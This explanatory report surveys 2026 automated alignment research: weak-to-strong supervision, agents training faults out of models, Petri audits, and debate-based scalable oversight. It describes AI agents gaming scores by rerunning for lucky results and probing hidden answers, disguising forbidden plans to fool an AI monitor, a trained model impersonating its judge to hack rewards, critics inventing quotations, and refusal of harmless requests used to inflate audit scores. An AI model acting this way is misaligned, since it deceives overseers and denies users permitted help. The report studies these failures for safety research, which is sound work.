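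Besides choosing the research directions, people picked a problem with a clear score, built the datasets, worked hard to remove easy ways of cheating and caught much of the cheating that remained. Clark understates their role by describing the choice of directions as the only meaningful part of it.

### Where the methods stopped working

The researchers applied two of the best methods from the chat data to mathematics and coding. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, which was still double the best human-tuned result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse than its teacher on coding. That method relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

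They also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger commercial model, using Anthropic's production training systems. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues identify the method as EM posterior, which had scored well below the best on the chat data. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* instead reported a failure of the winning method, and Anthropic's own summary also describes the tested method as the agents' most effective. Nobody has reported how the best method does on Sonnet 4.

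The method uses the strong model's own predictions to correct the teacher's labels. It probably failed because Sonnet 4's base model favored one answer over another only very weakly when it had to answer with a single letter, which left little to correct the labels with. The researchers think they may have asked in the wrong way, and that letting the model reason before answering might have helped.

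That is plausible, but the same excuse could be made for almost any failed transfer. The evidence supports the claim that agents are good at finding methods that suit the particular models and data they are given. Some of those methods also work elsewhere, but nobody can tell which without trying them. A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), found fixes for specific faults that also worked on larger models.

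### Gaming the score

The agents repeatedly raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. They found accidental patterns in the data that revealed the answers. In mathematics, for example, the most common solution was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the teacher. They also ran the same training many times and kept the result that happened to score highest, and they worked out some hidden answers by altering their predictions and watching how the score changed.

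Keeping the luckiest result inflates the measured score. If chance alone typically moves a method's score by 0.03 in either direction, the best of 100 identical runs will score about 0.075 too high. An agent that then builds on that run will treat a chance gain as a real improvement.

None of the authors had predicted these tricks, and when the authors blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and still gamed the score.

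The harder test examples didn't expose the problem either. In mathematics and coding, tricks that exploited patterns in the data also worked on them, presumably because they had the same patterns. The researchers therefore used the chat data, which was more resistant to such tricks, for the main experiment. Even there, the agents could consult the test as often as they wanted, so it was no longer a held-out test (one kept hidden during development), and the 0.97 is probably a little too high. The results on mathematics and coding are better evidence, because the agents hadn't developed those methods on that data.

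Anyone who repeats the experiment should have the agents work on several datasets at once, then test the finished methods on new ones that the agents can't query. People also need to read the methods, since they can't tell from a high score how an agent got it. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from coming up with ideas and trying them to designing good tests.

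Agents aren't yet good at removing that bottleneck. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent build tests of AI research ability. When it worked alone, its best test was so easy that Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. A one-sentence instruction from a person helped a little. When people gave detailed instructions and chose the source material, Claude Opus 5 scored about 66 on one test and 84 on another. The size of the difference is uncertain because the agent worked alone in only one run and picked its own subject for it. The agents in *Athanor* had a related weakness. They checked the format of their data but rarely checked whether it was correct.

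### Would a general solution unlock research that can't be scored?

Wen and colleagues claim that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let AI bootstrap its way into research that has no score. Anthropic suggests this might work by having agents first develop a training method on crisp tasks, where correct answers are known. Developers would then apply the method to a fuzzy task, such as judging whether someone has planned a research project well. People's rough judgements would be the weak labels, and if the method worked, the stronger model would become a better judge than those people. It could then grade other agents' research.

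A method that worked on every task would also work on a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, but finding out whether it does is hard. PGR compares the student with a ceiling, and measuring that ceiling requires correct answers, which nobody has for such a task. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers would have to predict, rather than measure, how well the training carries over. EleutherAI makes much the same point about its own results. Even if a model happens to learn the right thing, somebody has to verify that with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

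So a developer would have to decide whether judging research plans is similar enough to the tasks on which the method succeeded. That is itself a difficult, fuzzy judgement. The results so far give little reason for confidence, because a method can succeed on mathematics and do harm on coding, even though both tasks only involve judging whether an answer is right. Still, making one such judgement, with years to study it, would be better than making thousands about individual pieces of research.

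Burns and colleagues also caution that human mistakes may be easier to copy than those of a small AI model. In their experiments, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, but those students had never learned to imitate small models. Future AI will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, and might learn to do that instead of giving its own best answer.

The other is that today's strong models have read plenty of human work at the level the experiments try to draw out. Superhuman AI wouldn't have superhuman alignment research to read, so its abilities might be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues partly answer this with a result from image recognition, where a student whose original training included no labels still did much better than its weak teacher.

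The little direct evidence on fuzzy tasks is not encouraging. Jan Leike, who co-authored the Anthropic experiment, admits in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could do the engineering but could not answer two research questions that had no fixed score.

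The chat data is some evidence for the claim, because judging which of two replies is better is a fairly fuzzy task. A stronger test would use questions that look just as fuzzy but have answers that experts can establish at great expense, or that become known later, such as which of several research projects succeeded. Developers could hide those answers, train a student on hasty human judgements and see how much of the gap it recovers. Burns and colleagues suggest a version in which schoolchildren supervise today's best models. If methods developed on crisp tasks kept working in tests like these, the claim would be much more believable.

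Leike doesn't think automated alignment research has to wait for this. He argues that researchers can already measure progress in several areas, for example by tracking how often a model misbehaves when another AI tries to provoke it, and that agents can work on those areas now. The Anthropic experiment supports that more modest plan. It also shows how carefully progress must be measured, because agents that can run hundreds of experiments will find flaws in a test as well as solutions to the problem.

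## AI agents that train known faults out of other models

Researchers have public benchmarks for some common faults in AI models, such as lying under pressure or leaking private information. An agent can work to raise a model's score on such a benchmark, so repairing these faults should be one of the easier parts of alignment research to automate. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in other models with very little human help. Five months later, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a much larger test, in which agents worked on ten faults, one at a time, in small public models.

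### How the agents worked

Four AI agents first searched the literature on a fault and wrote a shared survey of published methods, with instructions for reproducing them. Then five automated alignment researchers running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours hill-climbing, which means improving a method by repeated trials against a score. In each trial, an agent:

1. read the survey and the other agents' results, and chose a method
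2. wrote a short paper explaining the method, before it had any results
3. submitted its code to a monitor, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, which could reject it
4. trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on a single processor
5. sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring, then posted the score and the code for the other agents to use.

The monitor rejected code that trained on benchmark questions or taught the faulty model to copy a stronger one. Copying would have been an easy way to fix a small model, but it wouldn't help with the most advanced model, which has nothing stronger to copy. A second monitor rejected papers that didn't match their code. The agents wrote their papers before seeing which methods worked, so they couldn't make up a new explanation afterward.

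*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a later version of the study, describes one of the agents' methods for training out deception. The faulty model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, would name Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked directly but go along with a document that said Sydney. The agent wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so the model had to learn to respond to that difference. It trained the model to confirm the true statement and correct the false one, using answers the model had given when nobody was pressuring it. The agent also mixed in harmless instructions about formatting, because a model that learns to ignore misleading text may start ignoring everything that comes with a question.

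### A score that rewards broad improvement

Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues used a measure much like the performance gap recovered, with the original model as the starting point and a perfect score as the ceiling:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 0.5 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.02 on the third, the ordinary average is 0.34, but the geometric mean is about 0.17. A method that closes none of the gap on even one benchmark scores zero.

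This rule matters because a method can do very well on one benchmark without fixing the fault. The later version describes a team that tried to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in its input, using only one benchmark to measure progress. The winning method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2 percent of the gap on one and made the model 12 percent worse on the other.

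For every fault, the researchers also kept one benchmark entirely hidden from the agents, using the operating system to block access to it. They tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, and rejected methods that made it clearly worse at any of these.

### Petri, an automated audit

Petri is a tool for testing how a model behaves in a long conversation with someone who is trying to get it to misbehave, which may differ from how it answers a benchmark's fixed list of questions. A researcher writes a short instruction describing what to investigate. An AI auditor then plans a scenario and simulates everyone and everything the tested model interacts with, including its users and software tools. The auditor can adapt to what the model does, or go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. An AI judge then scores the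 transcript.

One example is a behaviour that few people would have thought to write a benchmark for. Anthropic had models summarise documents for a fictional company and hid evidence of wrongdoing deep in the files. Some models tried to report the company without being asked to, even when the "wrongdoing" was putting sugar in candy.

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has since handed it to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people would see its results as neutral. But Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge, so Claude models proposed the repairs, approved the code and scored the final test. These models may have similar standards for good behaviour. Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested, a problem that Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reduced but did not eliminate.

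### Which faults the agents repaired

The agents improved the models on all ten faults. Chen and colleagues report these results for the best methods:

| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
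| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
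| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The leading method for each fault also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Several of the larger models came from different developers, so the agents hadn't just found quirks of one model. The methods transferred better than in the weak-to-strong experiment, where a method that worked on mathematics failed on code.

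The repaired models were also safer in the Petri audits on almost every fault, but by widely varying amounts. Petri scores the worst behaviour in a conversation from 1 to 10, with 1 the safest. For prompt injection, the best method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, the best method lowered it only from 7.5 to about 5.7, roughly 28 percent of the way to a perfect 1, although the same method had closed 82 percent of the gap on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did just as well in the audit as the winner. The researchers audited only four methods for each of these two faults, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that much of the later optimisation on deception improved the benchmark score without making the model more honest.

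The repairs also made all ten models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. A model that lies less but is worse at doing what people ask is only partly better aligned. The models still passed the check on general ability because its tests were too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

The researchers toned down their claims accordingly. The first version says that the agents improved safety "while preserving general capability", and the later one says "largely preserving". The later version also replaces "Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures" in the title with "Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures". It also drops the claim that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a repair works, which was misleading because fallible humans had chosen the benchmarks. In the blog version, Chen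 and colleagues added "largely" to the summary but kept the old title. Anthropic's own summary still says that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities".

### The contest with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. These researchers had up to eight hours to describe a training method, which the team then carried out. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents beat the best human idea for each one, after 6.4 hours on average. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10 percent of the gap, compared with the agents' 67 percent.

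Running five agents for 6.4 hours cost about $130, or about $4 an hour each, not counting the processors they used for training. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200.

But the contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers had to submit a method they had never run, whereas the agents saw a score after every trial and could fix what had gone wrong. Every human idea scored zero on three of the seven faults, but a method scores zero if it fails to help on a single benchmark or fails the check on general ability. A researcher who saw such a result would have changed something and tried again.

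The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so part of it is luck. It would be fairer to compare the human ideas with the agents' first attempts, or to give people the same two days, processors and feedback the agents had.

Human ideas didn't make good starting points for the agents either. The team ran the agents 30 times with a human idea to build on and 30 times without, and the agents did about equally well both ways. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that their agents improved faster when each had its own vague starting direction. On jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made their methods more varied at first, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 trials.

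One reason may be that researchers have already studied these faults heavily, and all the agents read the same survey. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods were versions of one published technique. The study is therefore better evidence that agents can adapt and tune known methods than that they can invent new ones. Human researchers may not have been much more original, though. AI judges rated the human ideas for sycophancy and power seeking slightly less novel than the agents' winning methods.

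### A weaker model repairs a stronger one

In the main experiments, a strong model repaired much weaker ones. Bootstrapping requires a weaker model to repair a stronger one, so Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version had received some initial safety training but not most of what Anthropic normally does before release.

Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten faults at once, with Petri providing the score. It could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72 percent. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples, whereas Meta used over 1.4 million human comparisons to train its Llama 2 chat model.

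This is the closest anyone in the study came to having Agent N align Agent N+1, and the result is impressive. It still leaves most of the bootstrapping plan untested:

- **The step was tiny.** On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the early Opus 4.8 scores 158.
- **The agent practised on the exam.** In the main experiments, the agents never saw their Petri results. Here Petri was the score that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise, so the 65 percent is probably flattering.
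- **The test covered ten known faults.** Anthropic's normal training has to deal with many others, so it isn't surprising that it uses more data. Anthropic's claim that the new solution is "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" compares a narrow job with a broad one.
- **Nobody tested whether the repair would last.** Developers often continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and this could bring the faults back.

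Sonnet 5 also did only half of Agent N's job. It improved its successor's behaviour on an audit that people had set up, but it didn't have to decide which faults to look for or whether the successor was safe to release. A good audit score would be one part of an overall safety assessment, and it is weak evidence about whether a model is scheming.

Making the model refuse more requests was also an easy way to raise its audit score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports a similar experiment in which agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour in a public model with 32 billion parameters. The best version that passed every check scored about 22 out of 100. Another scored 48, but it failed the researchers' checks because it also refused harmless requests. Refusing too much was a factor in 69 of the 73 rejections. Chen and colleagues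 had expected this trick and planned a check for it, which Sonnet 5 also faced, but a trick that nobody expected would have looked like progress.

### Cheating, and what could go wrong next

After each run, Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor read everything the agents had done, including their written reasoning. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 trajectories, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one cheating method, a lucky repeat, reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none was among the methods the researchers reported.

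The repeats matter least, because researchers can run the winning method again and check whether it scores as well. The disguised plans are more worrying even though they failed, because the agents were trying to mislead the system meant to keep them honest. The 2.4 percent also includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but says future models might not.

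Chen and colleagues predict that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring, overfit the hidden test or report only its best runs. They suggest using agents to develop better monitoring, and training them to reason more openly.

They also expect progress to slow. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour of training to test. Some serious faults may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, and researchers might need many such runs to see the fault. Alignment research would then improve more slowly than AI capabilities, which are easier to measure. One possible remedy is to train a model to predict which experiments will succeed, so that agents run only the most promising ones.

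The hardest faults to train out are those with no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too rare in earlier models for anyone to bother measuring. Agents then have no score to improve. Gillen's objection that developers fix the visible faults first applies here too, and high scores on the measured faults could make developers overconfident about the unmeasured ones. Chen and colleagues propose training a model on the history of earlier AI generations to predict which faults the next one will have. That could work for faults that grow gradually across generations, but is less likely to for misbehaviour that only becomes possible once an AI is much more capable.

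### Benchmarks for other kinds of safety research

Agents do less well when they have to work out what is happening inside a model. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. In each of 20 tasks, an agent had to search 131,072 features for the one that best represented a concept, such as text in Portuguese. The agent wrote short texts and checked which features responded. An agent looking for Portuguese should also try English sentences about Portugal, to rule out features that respond to the country rather than the language.

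The best agent, running Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, against 85.6 for features that experts had chosen. The agents nearly matched the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts and not to others. They did much worse than the experts when Tan and colleagues strengthened the chosen feature to see whether the model would produce more of the concept, with the best agent scoring 31.5 and the experts 57.8. Agents often designed sensible experiments and then misread the results, which is a serious weakness in a safety researcher. The overall gap may be slightly exaggerated because one third of the score compares the chosen features with the experts' own, which automatically gives the experts 100 on that third.

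Agents also need to know which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and checked how often they preferred the same one as experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent agreement between human researchers. To get even that much agreement, Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their differences, and kept only the judgements the researchers felt strongly confident about. Models would probably match human opinion even less often on closer calls, where the human opinion would also be less clearly right.

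Each of these benchmarks covers a small part of the field. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) points out that as of late November no large, popular benchmark covered AI safety research as a whole, and proposes building one. It could show researchers which tasks they can safely delegate to which models, and it would give AI companies a reason to compete on safety research as they already do on capabilities. frmsaul accepts that people would still have to decide which measures are worth improving. If companies did compete on such a benchmark, it would need many different tasks, with some kept hidden. Otherwise, their models could end up like the one that improved by 71 percent on one test and got worse on another.

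## Using AI to help people judge AI output

Most alignment research has no benchmark, so someone has to read the result and decide whether it is any good. Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge unaided, usually by giving them AI help. The simplest such help is a chatbot. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who worked through hard questions with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without it.

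Suppose an AI system has written a 300-page report concluding that an old dam is safe, and an engineer has one afternoon to judge it. If the engineer wrongly approves the report, people may drown. If the developer uses the engineer's verdicts as rewards in training, the AI will learn to write more reports that look right to an engineer in a hurry. Alignment researchers care most about this use of verdicts in training, because a method that produces reliable verdicts on hard questions would also let developers train AI with those verdicts.

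### Critics and written principles

An AI critic reads the report and points out flaws. It might flag a flood estimate on page 212 that relies on rainfall records ending in 1987. The engineer can then check that page instead of hoping to notice the problem in 300 pages.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which AI critics helped people spot flaws in summaries and in AI-written code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious that critics will keep up with the work they check.

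Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a weaker AI judge a stronger model's solutions. The stronger model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims rather than just summarising them.

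Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Developers need this because rewarding wrong answers teaches the AI to produce more of them. Further rounds of rebuttal produced no measurable improvement, so one critique may be enough. But five pairings is a small sample, and every problem had an answer that a program could check.

AI feedback guided by written principles goes further and replaces most of the engineer's reading:

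1. People write down what a good report should do, for example "state how uncertain each estimate is".
2. An AI judge reads each report and scores it against these principles.
3. The developer trains the report-writing AI to get higher scores.

The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits it with showing that written principles can partly replace continuous human judgement. With a page of principles, an AI judge can give millions of verdicts, more than any team of engineers could. But the judge still has to work out whether a report meets the principles, and if it makes consistent mistakes, the model being trained will learn to exploit them.

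This can happen quickly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. The judge didn't have the correct answers, but the researchers did, so they could see when it was wrong. The trained model's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while its reward kept rising.

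It had learned to insert comments in which it pretended to be the judge. About 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments by 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. This judge only had to decide whether a final answer was correct. A judge applying vaguer principles would presumably be easier to exploit. Dam reports would have no answer key, so the developer would see only the rising reward.

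### Splitting up the work

Iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and two colleagues proposed in 2018, starts from the idea that people can answer a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it as a way of building a training signal out of those easier answers. For the dam, it would work like this:

1. The engineer splits "Is the dam safe?" into smaller questions, such as whether the spillway could carry the worst likely flood and whether the gates would open in a power cut.
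2. Copies of the current AI answer the smaller questions, splitting them again if necessary.
3. The engineer combines the answers into a verdict on the dam.
4. The developer trains a new AI to reach the same verdict directly.
5. The engineer starts again with copies of the new AI, which can handle larger questions.

An engineer with ten assistants can do more than an engineer alone. Each round of training is meant to produce a single assistant that can do what the team can, and the engineer then gets ten copies of it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) point out a weakness in this method: people have to divide up the work. An engineer who has never heard of a certain kind of failure won't ask about it, however good the assistants are.

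Recursive reward modelling instead splits up the job of evaluating the answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a series of reward models, which predict what people will prefer, each helping to train more capable systems. A developer might first use human ratings to train two helpers for simple jobs, one to check calculations and the other to summarise inspection records. The engineer would rate whole dam reports with their help, and those ratings would train a reward model for an AI that writes such reports. That AI could later help people evaluate something harder, such as a plan for every dam in the country.

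Both methods are forms of bootstrapping, and with either one, an AI's errors can carry over to the next AI. If the calculation checker consistently overlooks one kind of mistake, the engineer will overrate every report that contains it, and the next AI will learn from those ratings.

### Debate and its mathematics

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. Suppose the judge is an engineer reviewing a report on a dam. One system says the dam is safe, and the other says its spillway is too small. The first cites the report's flood calculation, and the second replies that the calculation uses the wrong area for the river basin. The first then cites the survey map on page 212, which the engineer can check to see who is right.

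The engineer has settled the argument by reading one page. But this works only if false claims are harder to defend than true ones, so that honesty is a debater's best way to win.

Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Their judge is limited to polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If one AI gives this judge a written proof, the judge can check answers to problems in the class NP, which includes large sudokus. If two AIs debate, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Mathematicians believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

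A board game shows why a second debater helps. To prove that White can force a win, one AI might have to write out a reply to every possible move by Black, which could fill more books than there are atoms in the universe. But if two perfect players play each other, the judge only has to see who wins one game.

The same method works for a long calculation. One debater claims that a calculation of about a million steps ends in "yes" and states the intermediate result at the halfway point. The other says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this with that half, and after 20 rounds the judge has only one step to check.

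The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes about the small question at the end. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues consider too strong an assumption in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training would produce perfect debaters.

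### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An honest debater with limited computing power can lose to an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater splits a false claim into many parts, so that both debaters know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it. This happened in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a thousand-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method could find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. To win, the honest debater has to say which range contains one, but it can't, even though both debaters know that the number isn't prime.

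The dam report could have the same problem. It might rest on a computer model with ten thousand components and claim that every one is right. The critic may see the dam leaking and be sure that the overall result is wrong, but still not know which component is wrong.

Prover-estimator debate changes what the critic has to do. The critic becomes an estimator, which no longer has to find the flaw:

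1. The prover splits its claim into parts.
2. The estimator says how likely the parts are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. The prover chooses a part and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. That part becomes the next claim, and the debaters repeat the process until a person can judge what is left.
5. The prover gains points when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's errors and loses points when it gets the direction wrong.

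Suppose, for simplicity, that only one of the ten ranges contains a factor of the thousand-digit number. The estimator can report that one of them does and give each a 10 percent chance. The prover can't find the factor either, so it can't show that any of these probabilities is wrong. If it picks a range at random, the estimator's probability will usually be off by only 0.1, and by only 0.01 after another round of the same trick, so the prover gains very little.

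Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can hold its own against any dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computing. An honest prover can also win, but only if it knows the answers to the parts and has a stable argument. Suppose that each part has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly. The argument is ρ-stable if

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

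Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and an argument concludes that most of them do. This argument has a ρ of 4, so a 1 percent chance of error in each study produces at most a 4 percent chance that the conclusion is wrong, however the errors are related. An argument with 50 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 50, so a 1 percent chance of error in each step could produce a 50 percent chance that the conclusion is wrong. The method rejects arguments that are too unstable, even correct ones. This is the right kind of error when deciding whether to release a powerful AI, but some true and important findings would lose the debate.

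The guarantees may also be hard to use in practice. The proof's limit on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks with every level of the argument. With a ρ of 4 and a depth of five, it is only 1/4,096, while the reward for a single round can be as high as 1. That signal might be too weak for training.

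The first version of the main theorem also contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the paper found the error and fixed it for the July 2026 version. This is encouraging in one way, because people can find such errors in mathematics.

Guan and Hou made the first attempt to train AI systems to play the full game, using questions about long passages of text. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. Their models were very small, mostly with one billion parameters, and often split a claim into parts that had little to do with it. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach, but they don't regard the result as a refutation. The result is weak evidence about capable models, which can at least split up a claim sensibly.

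### What happens in real debates

The most encouraging result comes from a second run of the mathematics experiment in which a model learned to impersonate its judge. This time, Kenton and colleagues added a critic that argued against each solution, and trained it together with the solver. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

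The judge now stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak instead of collapsing. That peak was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate closed about 45 percent of the small gap between those last two figures. The lasting accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

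But the critic also learned to fool the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, but this limit could also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. When they made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Giving the solver a chance to reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce a critic that fools the judge by default. They discuss a similar experiment by another team, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic got better at exploiting the judge.

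Debate can also help people judge AI output, though perhaps not enough to make their judgments reliable. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each person chose between two statements before and after reading an exchange. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but showed no real change (51.3 to 48.8 percent) after a conversation with a single AI that argued for one answer.

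An accuracy of 57.6 percent is still a poor basis for training, since guessing would get 50 percent right. A developer could do better by using only confident verdicts, since 74 percent of the judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right. Combining several judges' votes and giving more weight to confident ones reached 65.3 percent accuracy. Having the judges discuss the question with each other did not improve accuracy.

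Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. These models probably knew many of the facts already, so their results are a poor guide to questions beyond the judge's ability.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style could sway human judges. The 369 participants read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments with tricks such as jargon, padding or logical fallacies, without changing the underlying evidence. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit.

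Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an average trick would probably have a smaller effect. But training similarly selects for tricks that work, and it can try far more of them.

The 2026 results help explain why earlier ones seemed to conflict. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped both human and AI judges, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran a study that mostly let the judge see the same information as the debaters. Debate still beat advice from a single AI, but it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the benefit in the first study must have come from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than exposing bad reasoning.

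The engineer with the dam report is somewhere in between. They have the whole report but can't absorb 300 pages in an afternoon, so a debater that finds the right page is useful.

In some experiments, advice from a single AI was also too easy for debate to beat. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that one AI judge believed the lone adviser about 90 percent of the time. Michael and two colleagues then trained a better-calibrated judge for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) and found that this judge still became more accurate as the debaters got stronger.

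Few of these experiments test the mathematical argument for debate. The judge usually reads a short exchange and decides who was more convincing, whereas in the theorem the debaters narrow their dispute to one small point. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes deliberately having the judge evaluate the whole transcript. This makes debates less brittle, but some questions can then take an extreme amount of work to settle, and others may be impossible to settle.

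### When the overseer falls further behind

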